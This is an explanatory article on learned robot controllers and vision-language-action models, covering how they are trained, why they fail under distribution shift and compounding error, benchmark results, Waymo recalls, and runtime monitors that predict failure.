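# Hazards of learned robot controllers: how they fail, and how failures can be detected or limited

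## What is a learned robot controller?

A learned robot controller is software that uses a model trained on data for some or all of a robot's perception, planning and movement. Driverless taxis use such models, and so do the two-armed robots that several companies hope to sell for housework. A robot that repeats fixed motions needs every object to be in its expected place, which is unrealistic in a kitchen. A trained model is useful because it can often handle variation, such as an unfamiliar plate, but it can also fail in ways that a fixed program does not, sometimes near a person.

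### Written rules and trained models

In a hand-written control program, a person has set down what the robot does with each input. Many robot arms contain a small example, the proportional-derivative (PD) controller. It compares the angle a joint should have, $q^*$, with the angle it has, $q$, and drives the motor with

$$u = K_p\,(q^* - q) - K_d\,\dot q .$$

The motor pushes harder the further the joint is from its target, and the second term damps the motion. An engineer can read that line, work out how the joint will respond, and lower $K_p$ if the joint overshoots.

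A learned controller has no line of code for a rule such as "keep away from hands". *π0.7* (2026) describes a household model, built by the company Physical Intelligence, that has about 5 billion adjustable numbers, called parameters. A training procedure adjusted them slightly, over and over, until the model's outputs resembled a large body of examples, and no single parameter represents such a rule.

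Engineers have usually built robot controllers as a chain of modules, in which one program finds the objects, another plans a path, and a third drives the motors. Any of these programs can be learned while the others are hand-written, and a person can check what passes between them, such as a list of objects or a path. A vision-language-action model, or VLA, replaces the chain with one model that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs movements. Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, describe VLAs as the coming standard for general-purpose robots.

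The boundary of what counts as a vision-language-action model (VLA) is a little fuzzy. Kawaharazuka, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics*, reserve the name for systems that generate control commands directly, which excludes a language model that only chooses from a set of predefined skills. Such a system is still a learned controller, and a practical one, at least in simulation. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) describes a contest entry that used an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for 14 simulated chores, because the agent could solve some that the entry's own VLA could not. Hierarchical designs, which Kadam and Parsa (2026) review in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, fall between these two types. In these designs, one model writes a subtask or draws a path, and a second carries it out.

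### The policy and how it learns

The rule that turns what a robot observes into its next action is its policy. For a VLA it is a conditional probability distribution,

$$\pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_{\le t}, \ell),$$

the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives to action $a_t$ at time $t$, given the observations so far, $o_{\le t}$, and the instruction $\ell$. An observation is one or more camera images, usually with the robot's own joint positions. An action is a list of numbers, such as the next target angle for every joint. A distribution suits the job better than a single answer because there may be two good ways round a bottle, and their average goes through it.

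Kadam and Parsa report that most VLAs use only the current observation. A person who has just stepped behind a cupboard door is therefore missing from the model's input. Some newer models keep a short history. For example, *π0.7* takes up to six past frames per camera, one second apart.

The usual way to train a policy is behaviour cloning: copy the demonstrated action. People steer the robot through a task by remote control, and the recordings pair each observation with what the person did. Training then minimises

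$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\log \pi_\theta\big(a_t^{i} \mid o_{\le t}^{i},\, \ell^{i}\big).$$

Training adjusts $\theta$ to raise the probability the model gives to the action the person took at each moment of the $N$ recorded demonstrations. Demonstration $i$ has its own instruction $\ell^{i}$ and $T_i$ moments. If the actions come from a fixed list, the penalty at a given moment is 0.69 when the model gave the demonstrated action a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 when it gave that action a probability of 0.01.

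The formula contains no term for damage, so it penalises a two-centimetre deviation about as much over bare table as next to someone's fingers. Any care the robot takes around people has to come from the examples or from something added outside the policy.

Developers have started to go beyond plain copying. The training data for *π0.7* include failed attempts, and are labelled with a quality score from 1 to 5 and a marker for mistakes. At run time, the operators always request a score of 5 and no mistakes. Kadam and Parsa also describe a predecessor that learned from its own attempts and from experts' corrections, which roughly halved the failure rate on its hardest tasks. With these methods, the model learns that some actions are worse than others, but only by the standard that the labels measure.

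### Inside the model

A typical vision-language-action model (VLA) has three parts. The visual encoder divides each image into patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. Developers usually use an encoder already trained on captioned images from the web. The language backbone, a large neural network like those used in chatbots, processes these numbers together with the words of the instruction. The action decoder turns the result into commands that move the robot.

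Early decoders produced movements as if they were words. Google DeepMind's RT-2, the 2023 model that gave VLAs their name, divided each dimension of movement into 256 steps and output a step number for each. This was slow, and RT-2's largest version produced only one to three actions a second. Many recent models instead use an "action expert", a smaller network that starts from random numbers and refines them over a few passes into a smooth motion.

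They also predict many actions at once. An action chunk is a short sequence of future movements computed from a single observation, $(a_t, a_{t+1}, \ldots, a_{t+k-1}) \mid o_t$. In *BiGym 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of household tasks for humanoid robots, the widely used model π0.5 predicts 50 steps and carries out the first 16 before it takes in new images. At 50 steps a second, the robot moves for 0.32 seconds based on what *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) calls a "stale" observation.

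In ordinary work, acting on an old observation does little harm and may help, so it is more than a concession to slow hardware. Across 90 simulated tasks, Lazzati and colleagues found that a human demonstrator's action was easiest to predict from the observation ten steps earlier, apparently because people react with a lag and the recordings preserve it. Policies that always acted on an old observation did as well as policies that used chunks. Old observations become a problem when the scene has changed since they were made, which can easily happen around people.

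### One control cycle

Black, Brown and colleagues (2025) tested the π0.5 model on robots with a wheeled base, a lifting torso, two arms and four cameras: one facing forward, one facing back and one on each wrist. The robots tidied kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in the training data. One of these robots might be told to "clear the table" while somebody is still sitting there.

The cameras deliver their images and the joints report their positions. From all four images and the instruction, the model first writes a short subtask, say "pick up the plate". The action decoder then takes that subtask, the joint positions and the forward and wrist images, and produces a chunk. In symbols, with $\hat\ell$ for the subtask,

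$$\pi_\theta(a_{t:t+H}, \hat\ell \mid o_t, \ell) = \pi_\theta(a_{t:t+H} \mid o_t, \hat\ell)\;\pi_\theta(\hat\ell \mid o_t, \ell).$$

The factor that produces the movement does not receive the original instruction $\ell$. If the person said "clear the table but leave my glass", the glass is safe only as long as no subtask includes it. This factor does not receive the rear camera's images either, so someone standing behind the robot can affect its motion only through the few words of text in the subtask.

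The chunk gives the motors target positions for the arms and target speeds for the base 50 times a second. Simple PD controllers track these targets "without any additional trajectory planning or collision detection", as Black and colleagues put it. So the hand-written rule from the start of this section still runs at the lowest level, and it follows any target it receives. If the target lies on the far side of the sitter's forearm, the motor pushes towards it. This was a research robot, and a product could place a safety filter, a component that checks each movement, between the model and the motors. Once the arm has moved the plate, the cameras take the next picture.

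The computer that runs the controller need not be on the robot. The models Kadam and Parsa compared ran on desktop or data-centre processors or in the cloud, and several communicated with the robot over Wi-Fi or the internet, so their control loops depended on a network connection.

| Point in the cycle | Hazard that can enter there |
|---|---|
| Training and updates, before the robot starts | A new version loses an ability the old one had (regression); someone plants hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off (backdoor) |
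| Cameras and other sensors | The scene differs from the training data (distribution shift); a false signal passes for a real measurement (spoofing) |
| Instruction and subtask | The wording fits two objects; the named object is absent and the robot acts as if it were there |
| Choice of action chunk | The model gives high confidence to a wrong movement |
| Computer and network | The chunk arrives late; an intruder changes the model or its commands |
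| Movement and its result | The robot misses its grasp, tries again and makes matters worse |
| People nearby | Someone relies on the robot more than its record warrants (overtrust) |

### Why these failures are hard to catch

When a motor breaks, the joint stops following its target and the gap $q^* - q$ grows. A few lines of code can detect this and cut the power. This check would miss a bad target from a policy, because the joint still follows the target, the gap stays small, and every component passes its self-test.

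When a learned controller fails, there is no faulty line of code to correct. Engineers can gather more examples and retrain it, but that may change behaviour that used to work. Finding the cause in the training data is also hard, because the examples can come from many different sources. In the first stage of training π0.5, 97.6% of the examples came from sources other than mobile robots doing housework, such as other kinds of robot and captioned web pictures.

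Robot controllers also differ from chatbots in the effects of their mistakes. A chatbot's wrong answer on a screen does nothing until somebody acts on it, whereas Li, Yin and colleagues point out that no content filter can undo a robot's unsafe movement. Chatbots that operate other software can also do lasting damage, so this difference is smaller than it used to be. A robot's mistake also changes what its cameras record next. After knocking over a glass, the robot faces a wet table and broken pieces, which the demonstrations may never have included, so one error can lead to more. *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware* (2023), one of the two papers that introduced action chunks, named this compounding of errors as its main challenge.

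An arm moving at half a metre per second travels 16 centimetres during those 0.32 seconds. To stop it, a bystander has to notice the problem, decide to act and reach a stop button. An automatic check is faster, but it also takes some of that time, and even a correct veto can't prevent contact if it arrives too late.

### Accident and attack

Some failures are accidental, caused by things like low sun, an unusual mug or a careless update. In an attack, someone causes the failure deliberately. They can tamper with the training data or the model before the robot is used, or interfere during use with what the robot senses, the instructions it receives or the computers it depends on. Accidents and attacks can look identical from the outside. An arm may miss a cup because of glare from a window or because someone aimed a lamp at the camera, and the error spreads in the same way. *Safety in Embodied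 AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 500 papers, traces how a misclassified object leads to flawed reasoning, unsafe plans and dangerous movement.

However, accidents and attacks require different evidence. Trials in ordinary homes can estimate how often glare spoils a grasp, but even a 99% success rate in those trials reveals little about the risk from an attacker, who looks for a rare input that causes a failure and then uses it every time. The remedies also differ. More varied training data may help with glare but will not keep an intruder off the network.

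### What the crash records leave out

Robotaxis are the best-documented fleet of robots with learned parts, largely because of one US rule. *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), issued by the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, requires the companies it names to report crashes on public roads if an automated driving system was running at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. They must report a crash within five days if it involves a death, a hospital trip, an airbag deployment, a tow-away, or a collision with a pedestrian or cyclist, and must report lesser crashes monthly. In May 2026 NHTSA called such reports "a primary source of information" on possible defects in these systems.

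Public crash reports seldom show whether a learned or a hand-written part failed. NHTSA's order on crash reporting treats an automated driving system as a single unit, defining it as the hardware and software that "collectively" do the driving. The agency's guide to the public files, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, lists the vehicle, the road, the object struck and a narrative, among other items, but not the component at fault. Companies may also ask to keep three items confidential: the version of the automation, whether the vehicle was within the conditions it was designed for, and the narrative. These are the most useful items for studying learned controllers, because the version would help to expose a bad update, the conditions would help to expose an unfamiliar setting, and the narrative is the most likely to give a cause.

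Early reports may also be incomplete, and companies don't have to investigate further to complete them. The files don't include mileage or fleet size, so they are not enough on their own to calculate a crash rate.

*Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two fatal crashes involving Teslas that were standing still in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged. The system requires an attentive human driver. Tesla redacted the reasons the cars stopped, so nobody can tell from the public file whether a perception model, a written rule or something else stopped them. The order applies only to vehicles on public roads, so it does not cover a household robot arm that injures someone.

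## Why do learned robots fail in unfamiliar conditions?

Training pushes a policy towards the demonstrated action in the situations that the demonstrations contain, and puts no direct constraint on its output anywhere else. A distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in the training data and those the robot meets in use. If $P_{\text{train}}(o,\ell)$ is the probability of finding observation $o$ with instruction $\ell$ in the training data, and $P_{\text{use}}(o,\ell)$ is the same probability once the robot is at work, there is a shift whenever

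$$P_{\text{use}}(o,\ell) \neq P_{\text{train}}(o,\ell).$$

By this definition there is always some shift, since no two kitchens are identical, but most of it is harmless. Shift is dangerous when the robot meets situations so rare in training that the examples did little to determine how the policy behaves in them.

### What can change

A robot that learned to load a dishwasher in one kitchen can face several kinds of change. Evening light or a patterned worktop changes how the scene looks, but the old movement would still work. If someone raises the rack or knocks the camera, the geometry changes, and the policy has to map the camera image to a different movement. The robot's own state can also differ, for instance if the arm starts folded when every demonstration began with it raised. The task can change too, for instance if someone asks the robot to keep the knives out of the dishwasher.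 A policy may handle one of these changes well and another badly.

### How a small error grows

A robot can also cause a shift itself, for example by knocking over a glass and wetting the table, so $P_{\text{use}}$ depends on the policy. Much smaller errors can also cause a shift. A skilled person steering the arm seldom lets the gripper drift two centimetres to the side of a cup, so the recordings contain few pictures of that situation. If the policy lets the gripper drift there, its next action is less reliable and may move the gripper further off. This is called compounding error.

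Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell published the standard bound on it in 2010. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, give a short argument for it. Suppose a task has $H$ steps, each step that goes wrong costs 1, and the policy has a probability $\epsilon$ of departing from the expert's action at any step. The first departure comes at step $t$ with probability $\epsilon(1-\epsilon)^{t-1}$. If the robot is completely lost from then on, it pays for all the remaining $H-t+1$ steps, so the expected cost is

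$$\sum_{t=1}^{H}\epsilon(1-\epsilon)^{t-1}(H-t+1)\;\lesssim\;\min\{H,\ \epsilon H^2\}.$$

With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $H = 50$, the bound is $0.001 \times 50^2 = 2.5$ lost steps. If each error affected only the step on which it happened, the expected number of lost steps would be $0.001 \times 50 = 0.05$. The sum is about 1.25, half the bound, because on average half the task is left when the first error happens. Over 500 steps, a policy that is right 99.9% of the time would lose about 107 steps on average, or a fifth of the task, compared with 0.5 steps if errors did not compound.

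The assumption that the robot never returns to familiar conditions is pessimistic, since a policy trained on recoveries may well do so. But Rajaraman and colleagues proved that for any learning method, not just plain copying, there is some task on which the learner's shortfall from the expert's performance grows with $H^2$, even if the learner can ask the expert for advice as it goes. They could slow this growth to $H^{3/2}$ when the learner also knew exactly how each action changes the world, as it might from an accurate simulator.

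### Exponential growth with continuous movements

The quadratic bound counts each action as right or wrong, which makes sense for a choice from a fixed list. Joint angles are continuous, so a copied movement is nearly always slightly off, and what matters is how far off it is. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, showed that the growth can then be much worse. They constructed tasks for which

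$$\text{error when the policy runs}\;\gtrsim\; C^{H}\times\text{error on the demonstrations},\qquad C>1.$$

To illustrate, if $C$ were 1.1, an error would grow 117-fold in 50 steps.

These tasks look surprisingly benign. The expert is smooth and deterministic, and the machine is stable with or without the expert in control, meaning that the effect of a disturbance dies away exponentially. The proof considers two possible machines that cannot be distinguished from the demonstrations alone. Each machine has its own expert, whose corrections would stabilize that machine but destabilize the other. Applying no control would be safe on both, but it would not imitate the expert. Any smooth policy that does imitate the expert destabilizes one of the two machines, and small deviations then grow. When Simchowitz and colleagues simulated such a system, every learned policy eventually strayed further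 than no control did.

The result applies when the learner does not know how the machine responds to commands, cannot practise on it and cannot consult the expert. The policy must also be smooth and react only to the current state, and any randomness in it must be the same in every state. The result describes a worst case, using specially designed systems, so it doesn't show that a robot loading a dishwasher behaves this way. The result is stronger for machines that are unstable when left alone. On some of them, no method that learns only from recordings of the expert avoids exponential growth in error.

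Action chunks are one way out. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, proved that sufficiently long chunks prevent the exponential growth if the machine is stable without feedback. Their condition compares two runs, with states $x_t$ and $x'_t$ and commands $u_t$ and $u'_t$:

$$\|x_t-x'_t\| \le C\rho^{\,t-1}\|x_1-x'_1\| + C\sum_{k=1}^{t-1}\rho^{\,t-1-k}\|u_k-u'_k\|,\qquad 0<\rho<1.$$

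Because $\rho$ is below 1, a difference in starting position or past commands matters less with every step. While a chunk plays out, the policy doesn't react to its own small errors, and they fade. Many robot arms roughly meet this condition, because the simple PD controllers at the lowest level keep pulling the joints towards their targets. This is a second reason to use chunks, besides the lag in demonstrators' reactions that Lazzati and colleagues found. The drawback is that the robot still acts on an old observation until the chunk ends.

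The other solution is broader data. Simchowitz and colleagues showed that plain copying works, even on some machines that are unstable when left alone, if the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the usual path and the expert can steady the machine. To get such data, Zhang and colleagues added small random disturbances to the expert's actions during some of the demonstrations, so that the recordings included slightly wrong positions and the expert's response to them. On a simulated running robot, this simple method worked about as well as more elaborate ones that consult the expert repeatedly.

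### LIBERO-Plus

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured how large the effect of a shift in conditions can be. It took LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks on which many models had nearly perfect scores, and varied the object layout, camera viewpoint, robot's starting position, instruction wording, lighting, background textures and image noise. The resulting benchmark has 10,030 tasks.

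In the worst cases, success rates fell from about 95% to below 30%. The success rate of the VLA π0, a predecessor of π0.5, fell from 94.2% to 15.8% when the camera moved and to 6.6% when the arm started in a different position. None of the ten models tested exceeded 50.3% with a changed starting position. Fei and colleagues call these perturbations modest, but some were large, since the camera could be up to twice as far from the scene as in training.

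Changes in appearance did less damage to the better models. The success rate of OpenVLA-OFT, one of the strongest, fell 4.7 percentage points with new backgrounds and 11.3 with new lighting. Wrist cameras seem to explain much of the resistance to lighting changes, because their close view of the gripper changes less. When the main camera's picture was blacked out, three models that also had wrist cameras still succeeded in 43% to 67% of trials.

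Several models could still do their tasks with extra objects on the table, but success rates dropped sharply when the target object was in a new position. Fei and colleagues conclude that the models had partly memorised where objects were.

A real home usually differs from the training data in several ways at once, so tests that change one thing at a time may overestimate how often a robot will succeed there. If two changes acted independently and each left a robot with 80% of its usual success rate, together they would leave it with 64%. Fei and colleagues tested OpenVLA-OFT with pairs of changes, running 2,000 trials for each pair, and consistently found lower success than independence would predict.

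### Models that ignore the instruction

Rewording the instructions lowered the ten models' success rates by 25 points on average, the second-smallest drop among the seven types of change. Fei and colleagues tested whether this was because the models had a good grasp of language. On one group of tasks, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well with a blank instruction as with the original one. When the researchers changed the target to another object in the same scene, for instance from alphabet soup to tomato sauce, success fell almost to zero, and the robot still tended to carry out the original task.

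The most likely explanation is that the picture alone was usually enough to identify the task in training, so the models learned to go from picture to movement with little use of the words. This is less true of some models, such as the older OpenVLA, which lost 50 points when the instructions were reworded and so clearly depended on them. When a model makes little use of the words, people lose a safeguard they expect to have, because telling the robot to take the other bottle may not change what it does.

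### The 2026 scores

Newer models do much better on the same benchmark. *RoboSeed* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports an overall success rate of 80.0% for a version of the VLA ABot-M0 that the team trained itself. *SimpleMemVLA* (Yin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports 78.4% for a model that takes in up to about a minute of past video. Two other models learn to predict how the scene will change as well as what to do. *E0.5* (X-Era AI Lab, 2026) reports 88.8% for one, and *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% for the other. The table compares the newer models' success rates (%) with those of the best model that Fei and colleagues tested in 2025 without extra training.

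| What changed | OpenVLA-OFT, 2025 | Ma and colleagues | Yin and colleagues | *E0.5* | *ΔWAM* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera viewpoint | 56.4 | 65.7 | 76.9 | 84.4 | 60.9 |
| Robot's starting position | 31.9 | 60.8 | 68.4 | 83.7 | 96.2 |
| Object layout | 74.2 | 79.1 | 78.0 | 85.6 | 58.4 |
| Wording of the instruction | 79.5 | 83.9 | 68.6 | 88.0 | 91.2 |
| Image noise | 75.8 | 90.2 | 74.2 | 90.4 | 96.4 |
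| Lighting | 88.7 | 94.9 | 96.4 | 98.5 | 86.8 |
| Background | 93.3 | 94.1 | 96.8 | 95.5 | 94.1 |
| Overall, as reported | 69.6 | 80.0 | 78.4 | 88.8 | 87.8 |

In simulation, learned controllers now handle changes in lighting and background fairly easily. Most still struggle with changes in geometry, though the hardest kind of change varies by model. Ma and colleagues' model does worst when the starting position changes, while *ΔWAM* almost solves that problem but does badly when the camera or the objects move.

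The overall scores are only roughly comparable. Ma and colleagues, Yin and colleagues and the X-Era team all trained their models on LIBERO's standard demonstrations and then tested them on the 10,030 altered tasks without further training, so their protocols match in the most important respect. But the models had different prior training and take different inputs. The overall score in *ΔWAM* is also inconsistent with its category scores, which average about 83% when weighted by the number of tasks Ma and colleagues list in each category.

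*ΔWAM* also reports a rerun of π0 that scored 69.4%, compared with 53.6% in Fei and colleagues' evaluation. With a moved camera, the rerun scored 61.0% and the original 13.8%. Two evaluations of nominally the same model can differ this much, so a difference of a few points between scores from different papers means little.

A high score on LIBERO-Plus also doesn't mean that a model can handle shifts in general. The X-Era team ran the same trained model on LIBERO-PRO, another altered version of LIBERO, where it scored 55.4% overall, but only 23.1% when objects changed position and 22.2% when the task changed. In the same comparison, π0.5 scored 1.1% on changed tasks, so weak use of the instruction continued after the 2025 models.

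### Real robots

Two of these papers also report tests of physical robots in deliberately changed conditions. The X-Era team gave a humanoid and a two-armed robot three jobs: placing a computer mouse, packing a charger and putting rubbish in a bin. Each model had about 200 demonstrations per job, then ten trials per job with familiar objects and arrangements and ten with unfamiliar ones. In the unfamiliar trials, E0.5's success rate fell from 100% to 73.3% on the humanoid and from 86.7% to 66.7% on the other robot. π0.5's fell from 76.7% to 46.7% and from 80.0% to 63.3%. Part of the drop may be due to the extra items that the robots had to pick up in the unfamiliar version of the rubbish job.

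*ΔWAM* scored task progress from 0 to 1, with three trials per condition. When moving ingredients, π0.5 scored 0.73 in standard conditions, 0.53 under red light, and 0.10 with either green light or a new tabletop background.

Simulation predicts these results only loosely. E0.5 and ΔWAM both beat π0.5 on average in simulation and on hardware, but the size of the lead varied. E0.5 was 4 points ahead of π0.5 in simulation on LIBERO-Plus, while in unfamiliar conditions it was 27 points ahead on one real robot and 3 on the other.

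Simulation was also a poor guide to which changes matter. In the simulated tests reported in *ΔWAM*, π0.5 scored 96.9% with changed lighting and 94.6% with changed backgrounds, though both changes nearly stopped it on the real robot. The ΔWAM model scored 94.1% with changed backgrounds in simulation, but its progress at wiping a real whiteboard fell from 0.80 to 0.20 when the background changed. The simulated and real tests used different tasks, and there were very few trials. In ten trials, a robot with a true success rate of 50% has about a 90% chance of succeeding 3 to 7 times. Still, drops this large are a good reason not to assume that robots can handle new lighting and backgrounds.

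### More varied data and corrections

Adding variety to the training data can help much more with some changes in conditions than with others, even when the data cover all of them. Fei and colleagues retrained OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful simulated runs that included the same kinds of changes as their test. Its success rate with a moved camera rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, but its success rate with a changed starting position rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%.

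In the X-Era team's comparison on RoboTwin, a set of simulated tasks for two-armed robots, the model ABot-M0 trained only on tidy scenes succeeded in 57.4% of trials in tidy scenes and 30.4% in randomised ones. Ma and colleagues trained versions of ABot-M0 on both kinds of scene, and the gap nearly disappeared. One version succeeded in 85.7% of trials in tidy scenes and 85.3% in randomised ones. They also used about eleven times as many demonstrations, so the extra data, and not just its variety, could explain the result. They point out that once a model has trained on randomised scenes, testing it on such scenes no longer measures how well it performs in unfamiliar conditions.

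Varied rooms and objects do not by themselves supply examples of the robot's own mistakes. DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", is a method that does. Ross and colleagues introduced it in 2011:

1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let that policy control the robot, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what the right action would have been in each of them.
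4. Add the answers to the training data, retrain, and repeat.

The training data then include the places where the policy actually takes the robot, such as two centimetres to the side of the cup. But somebody has to let an imperfect robot make mistakes and then label them, which is slow and can be dangerous near people.

Rajaraman and colleagues' result implies that in the worst case, DAgger does no better than plain copying. In that case, a learner in a state it has never visited has no information about what the expert would do there or what any action would lead to. Many household mistakes are easier to recover from, and experts' corrections were part of the training that improved π0.7's predecessor. Many rounds of correction may also be unnecessary. In one simulated humanoid task, Zhang and colleagues found that disturbing the expert's actions worked more reliably than DAgger, which did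 worse when the early policies performed badly.

### Floods, closed lanes and limits on where a robot may go

In three recalls in 2026, the robotaxi company Waymo used a different remedy, restricting the conditions in which its vehicles operate. These recalls are also the best-documented recent cases of robots on public roads mishandling unusual conditions, although the stated causes are not simply distribution shift.

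On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to an impassable flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed with NHTSA, Waymo said the software could slow the car but not stop it after detecting a flooded lane. The report's wording places the fault in the software's response to the water, not in a failure to detect it. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) confirmed that the recall covered 3,791 driving systems.

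Waymo decided on the second recall on 8 June. It concerned freeway construction zones and covered 3,871 driving systems, according to NHTSA (2026). The Washington Times (2026) reports that cars in the Phoenix area drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones once on 11 April and five times on 19 April, and that seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between lane-closure cones on 18 May.

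Waymo's filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), says some of its robotaxis entered freeway construction zones because the software wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. Only the recognition failure sounds like a response to an unfamiliar scene, and such failures can have other causes. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* opened with the recognition failure alone, which makes the case look more like a perception failure than the filing does.

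Waymo began to install an update on 16 June to detect and avoid freeway construction zones, according to the recall summary *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026). The problem came back in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none with a collision or an injury. The third recall, reported on 30 November, covered 4,488 vehicles. These counts show that the update did not end the problem, but they don't give a rate without the number of freeway miles driven.

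In all three cases, Waymo restricted where or when its cars could drive. Engineers call the permitted conditions the operational design domain. After the flood, Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps. It temporarily restricted its cars' driving after the spring construction-zone incidents, and in November it stopped freeway trips everywhere, shortly after California banned them.

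A restriction like this can take effect within hours, and it works whether the fault lies in perception, in priorities or somewhere nobody has found yet. Companies treat it as temporary because it also removes part of the service.

A restriction works only as well as the system can tell when it applies. A car can reliably stay off freeways because they are on the map. A weather limit meant to keep the car off wet roads is less precise, because it will also close some dry roads and can miss a road flooded by a burst water main. Similarly, it is easy to keep a home robot out of the bathroom, but a rule that it may handle only familiar objects requires it to detect when an object is unfamiliar.

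## Can a robot tell when it is likely to fail?

A policy outputs a precise movement even in situations unlike any in its training data. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Lee and Har, 2026) describes a simulated arm that picked up a bowl correctly but set it down where the plate had been during training, although the plate had moved. *VLA-Scope* (Zhu, Liu and Liu, 2026) describes a policy that sent the commands to lift and carry an object the gripper had failed to grasp. Such actions are overconfident because the policy commits fully to a movement that is unlikely to work.

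Engineers can add a runtime monitor, a program that watches a robot at work and raises an alarm when failure looks likely. Current monitors usually identify failing runs better than chance, but in unfamiliar conditions they still miss many failures and interrupt many runs that would have succeeded.

### Confidence and calibration

Many VLAs don't report how probable their chosen action was, though that would be the obvious place to look for a warning. Models such as π0.5 turn random numbers into a movement without computing its probability, and OpenVLA-OFT outputs a single movement directly.

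Models that produce movements as if they were words give a probability for each step. *SAFE* (2025) tested whether these probabilities predict failure, using ROC-AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect monitor gives 1. Four scores computed from the probabilities of one model, OpenVLA, had ROC-AUCs between 0.44 and 0.54. For another model, π0-FAST, the range was 0.47 to 0.69.

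A likely reason is that the probability estimates what a demonstrator would do next, not whether the task will succeed. If there are two good ways round a bottle, each may get a probability of about a half, though either would work. A memorised movement towards a plate that is no longer there may get a probability close to 1.

Calibration is the match between a system's stated confidence and how often it is right. Suppose a robot states a 90% chance of success before each of 100 grasps, and 70 succeed. Before another 100 grasps it states 60%, and 58 succeed. It is overconfident by 20 percentage points in the first group and by 2 in the second. Weighting each gap by its share of the grasps gives the expected calibration error:

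$$0.5\times|0.90-0.70| + 0.5\times|0.60-0.58| = 0.11.$$

Researchers judge monitors mainly by how well they separate failing runs from successful ones, because a monitor can be well calibrated without doing this. For example, a robot that succeeds in 80% of its runs and always reports 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not indicate which runs will fail. Most monitors output a score that is not meant as a probability, and "calibrating" such a monitor usually means choosing the score at which it raises the alarm.

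In most of these tests, "failure" means that the robot did not complete its task. If the arm brushes someone's hand but still delivers the cup, the run counts as a success. A monitor trained on such labels is therefore not trained to flag that kind of contact.

### Unusual inputs

Some monitors check whether the robot's situation resembles the training data. Zhu and colleagues built a monitor for OpenVLA that does this before the arm moves. It averages the model's internal representation of the first image and of the instruction, and a simple classifier uses these averages to classify the input as familiar or unfamiliar. Another classifier identifies the type of change, such as a moved camera. If the input is unfamiliar, a third classifier estimates the risk of failure as the run goes on, based on the type of change, the size and unsteadiness of the movements so far, and a running average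 of the model's internal features.

They tested the monitor on ten simulated LIBERO tasks, with 500 familiar starting scenes and 1,400 runs in altered conditions. Each test used a task that they had left out of the monitor's training. The first classifier flagged 85% of the altered starts and 6% of the familiar ones. But the robot succeeded in 751 of the 1,400 altered runs, so an alarm based on unfamiliarity alone would often have been wrong. The failure rate was 27.5% when the layout changed and 77.5% when the camera moved.

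Watching the robot's movements helped predict failure, with ROC-AUC rising from 0.69 after 10 actions to 0.85 after 60. After 60 actions, the risk score was above the alarm threshold in 71% of the runs that would fail and 13% of those that would succeed. However, a monitor that stops the robot acts on its first alarm, and by action 60 the score had crossed the threshold at least once in 84% of the failing runs and 51% of the successful ones.

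### Disagreement among altered models

Lee and Har's method, perturbation-based failure detection (PFD), looks for situations in which small changes to the model lead to different movements. In their main tests it worked as follows:

1. Make four copies of the policy and change some of the parameters in each slightly and at random.
2. Give the original and the copies the same images, instruction and starting random numbers, and let each predict an action chunk.
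3. Measure how much the predictions differ, and average this over the last five chunks.
4. Raise an alarm if the average exceeds a threshold. Until then, the robot carries out only the original model's movements.

If a chunk contains $N$ numbers in all, and $y_m^{(k)}$ is model $k$'s prediction for the $m$-th of them, the disagreement is the average variance across the five models:

$$\text{disagreement}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{m=1}^{N}\operatorname{Var}\big(y_m^{(1)},\dots,y_m^{(5)}\big).$$

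Running a single model several times with different random numbers gives different movements, but these may all be good ones, such as passing a bottle on the left or on the right. Giving several models the same random numbers removes that source of variation. The models' remaining disagreement should be small where the training data made clear what to do and larger where they did not.

In 6,000 simulated runs of π0.5 on LIBERO-PRO, PFD had an average ROC-AUC of 0.87, compared with 0.81 for repeated sampling from one model. Its lowest score across the 12 groups of tasks was 0.64, in a group where objects had moved. Lee and Har also trained a real arm to move a green cup and tested it with a black one. Over 50 runs, PFD scored 0.86, while an older method that only measures how unusual the model's internal features are scored 0.95. Unfamiliarity may predict failure better when the robot has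 just one task.

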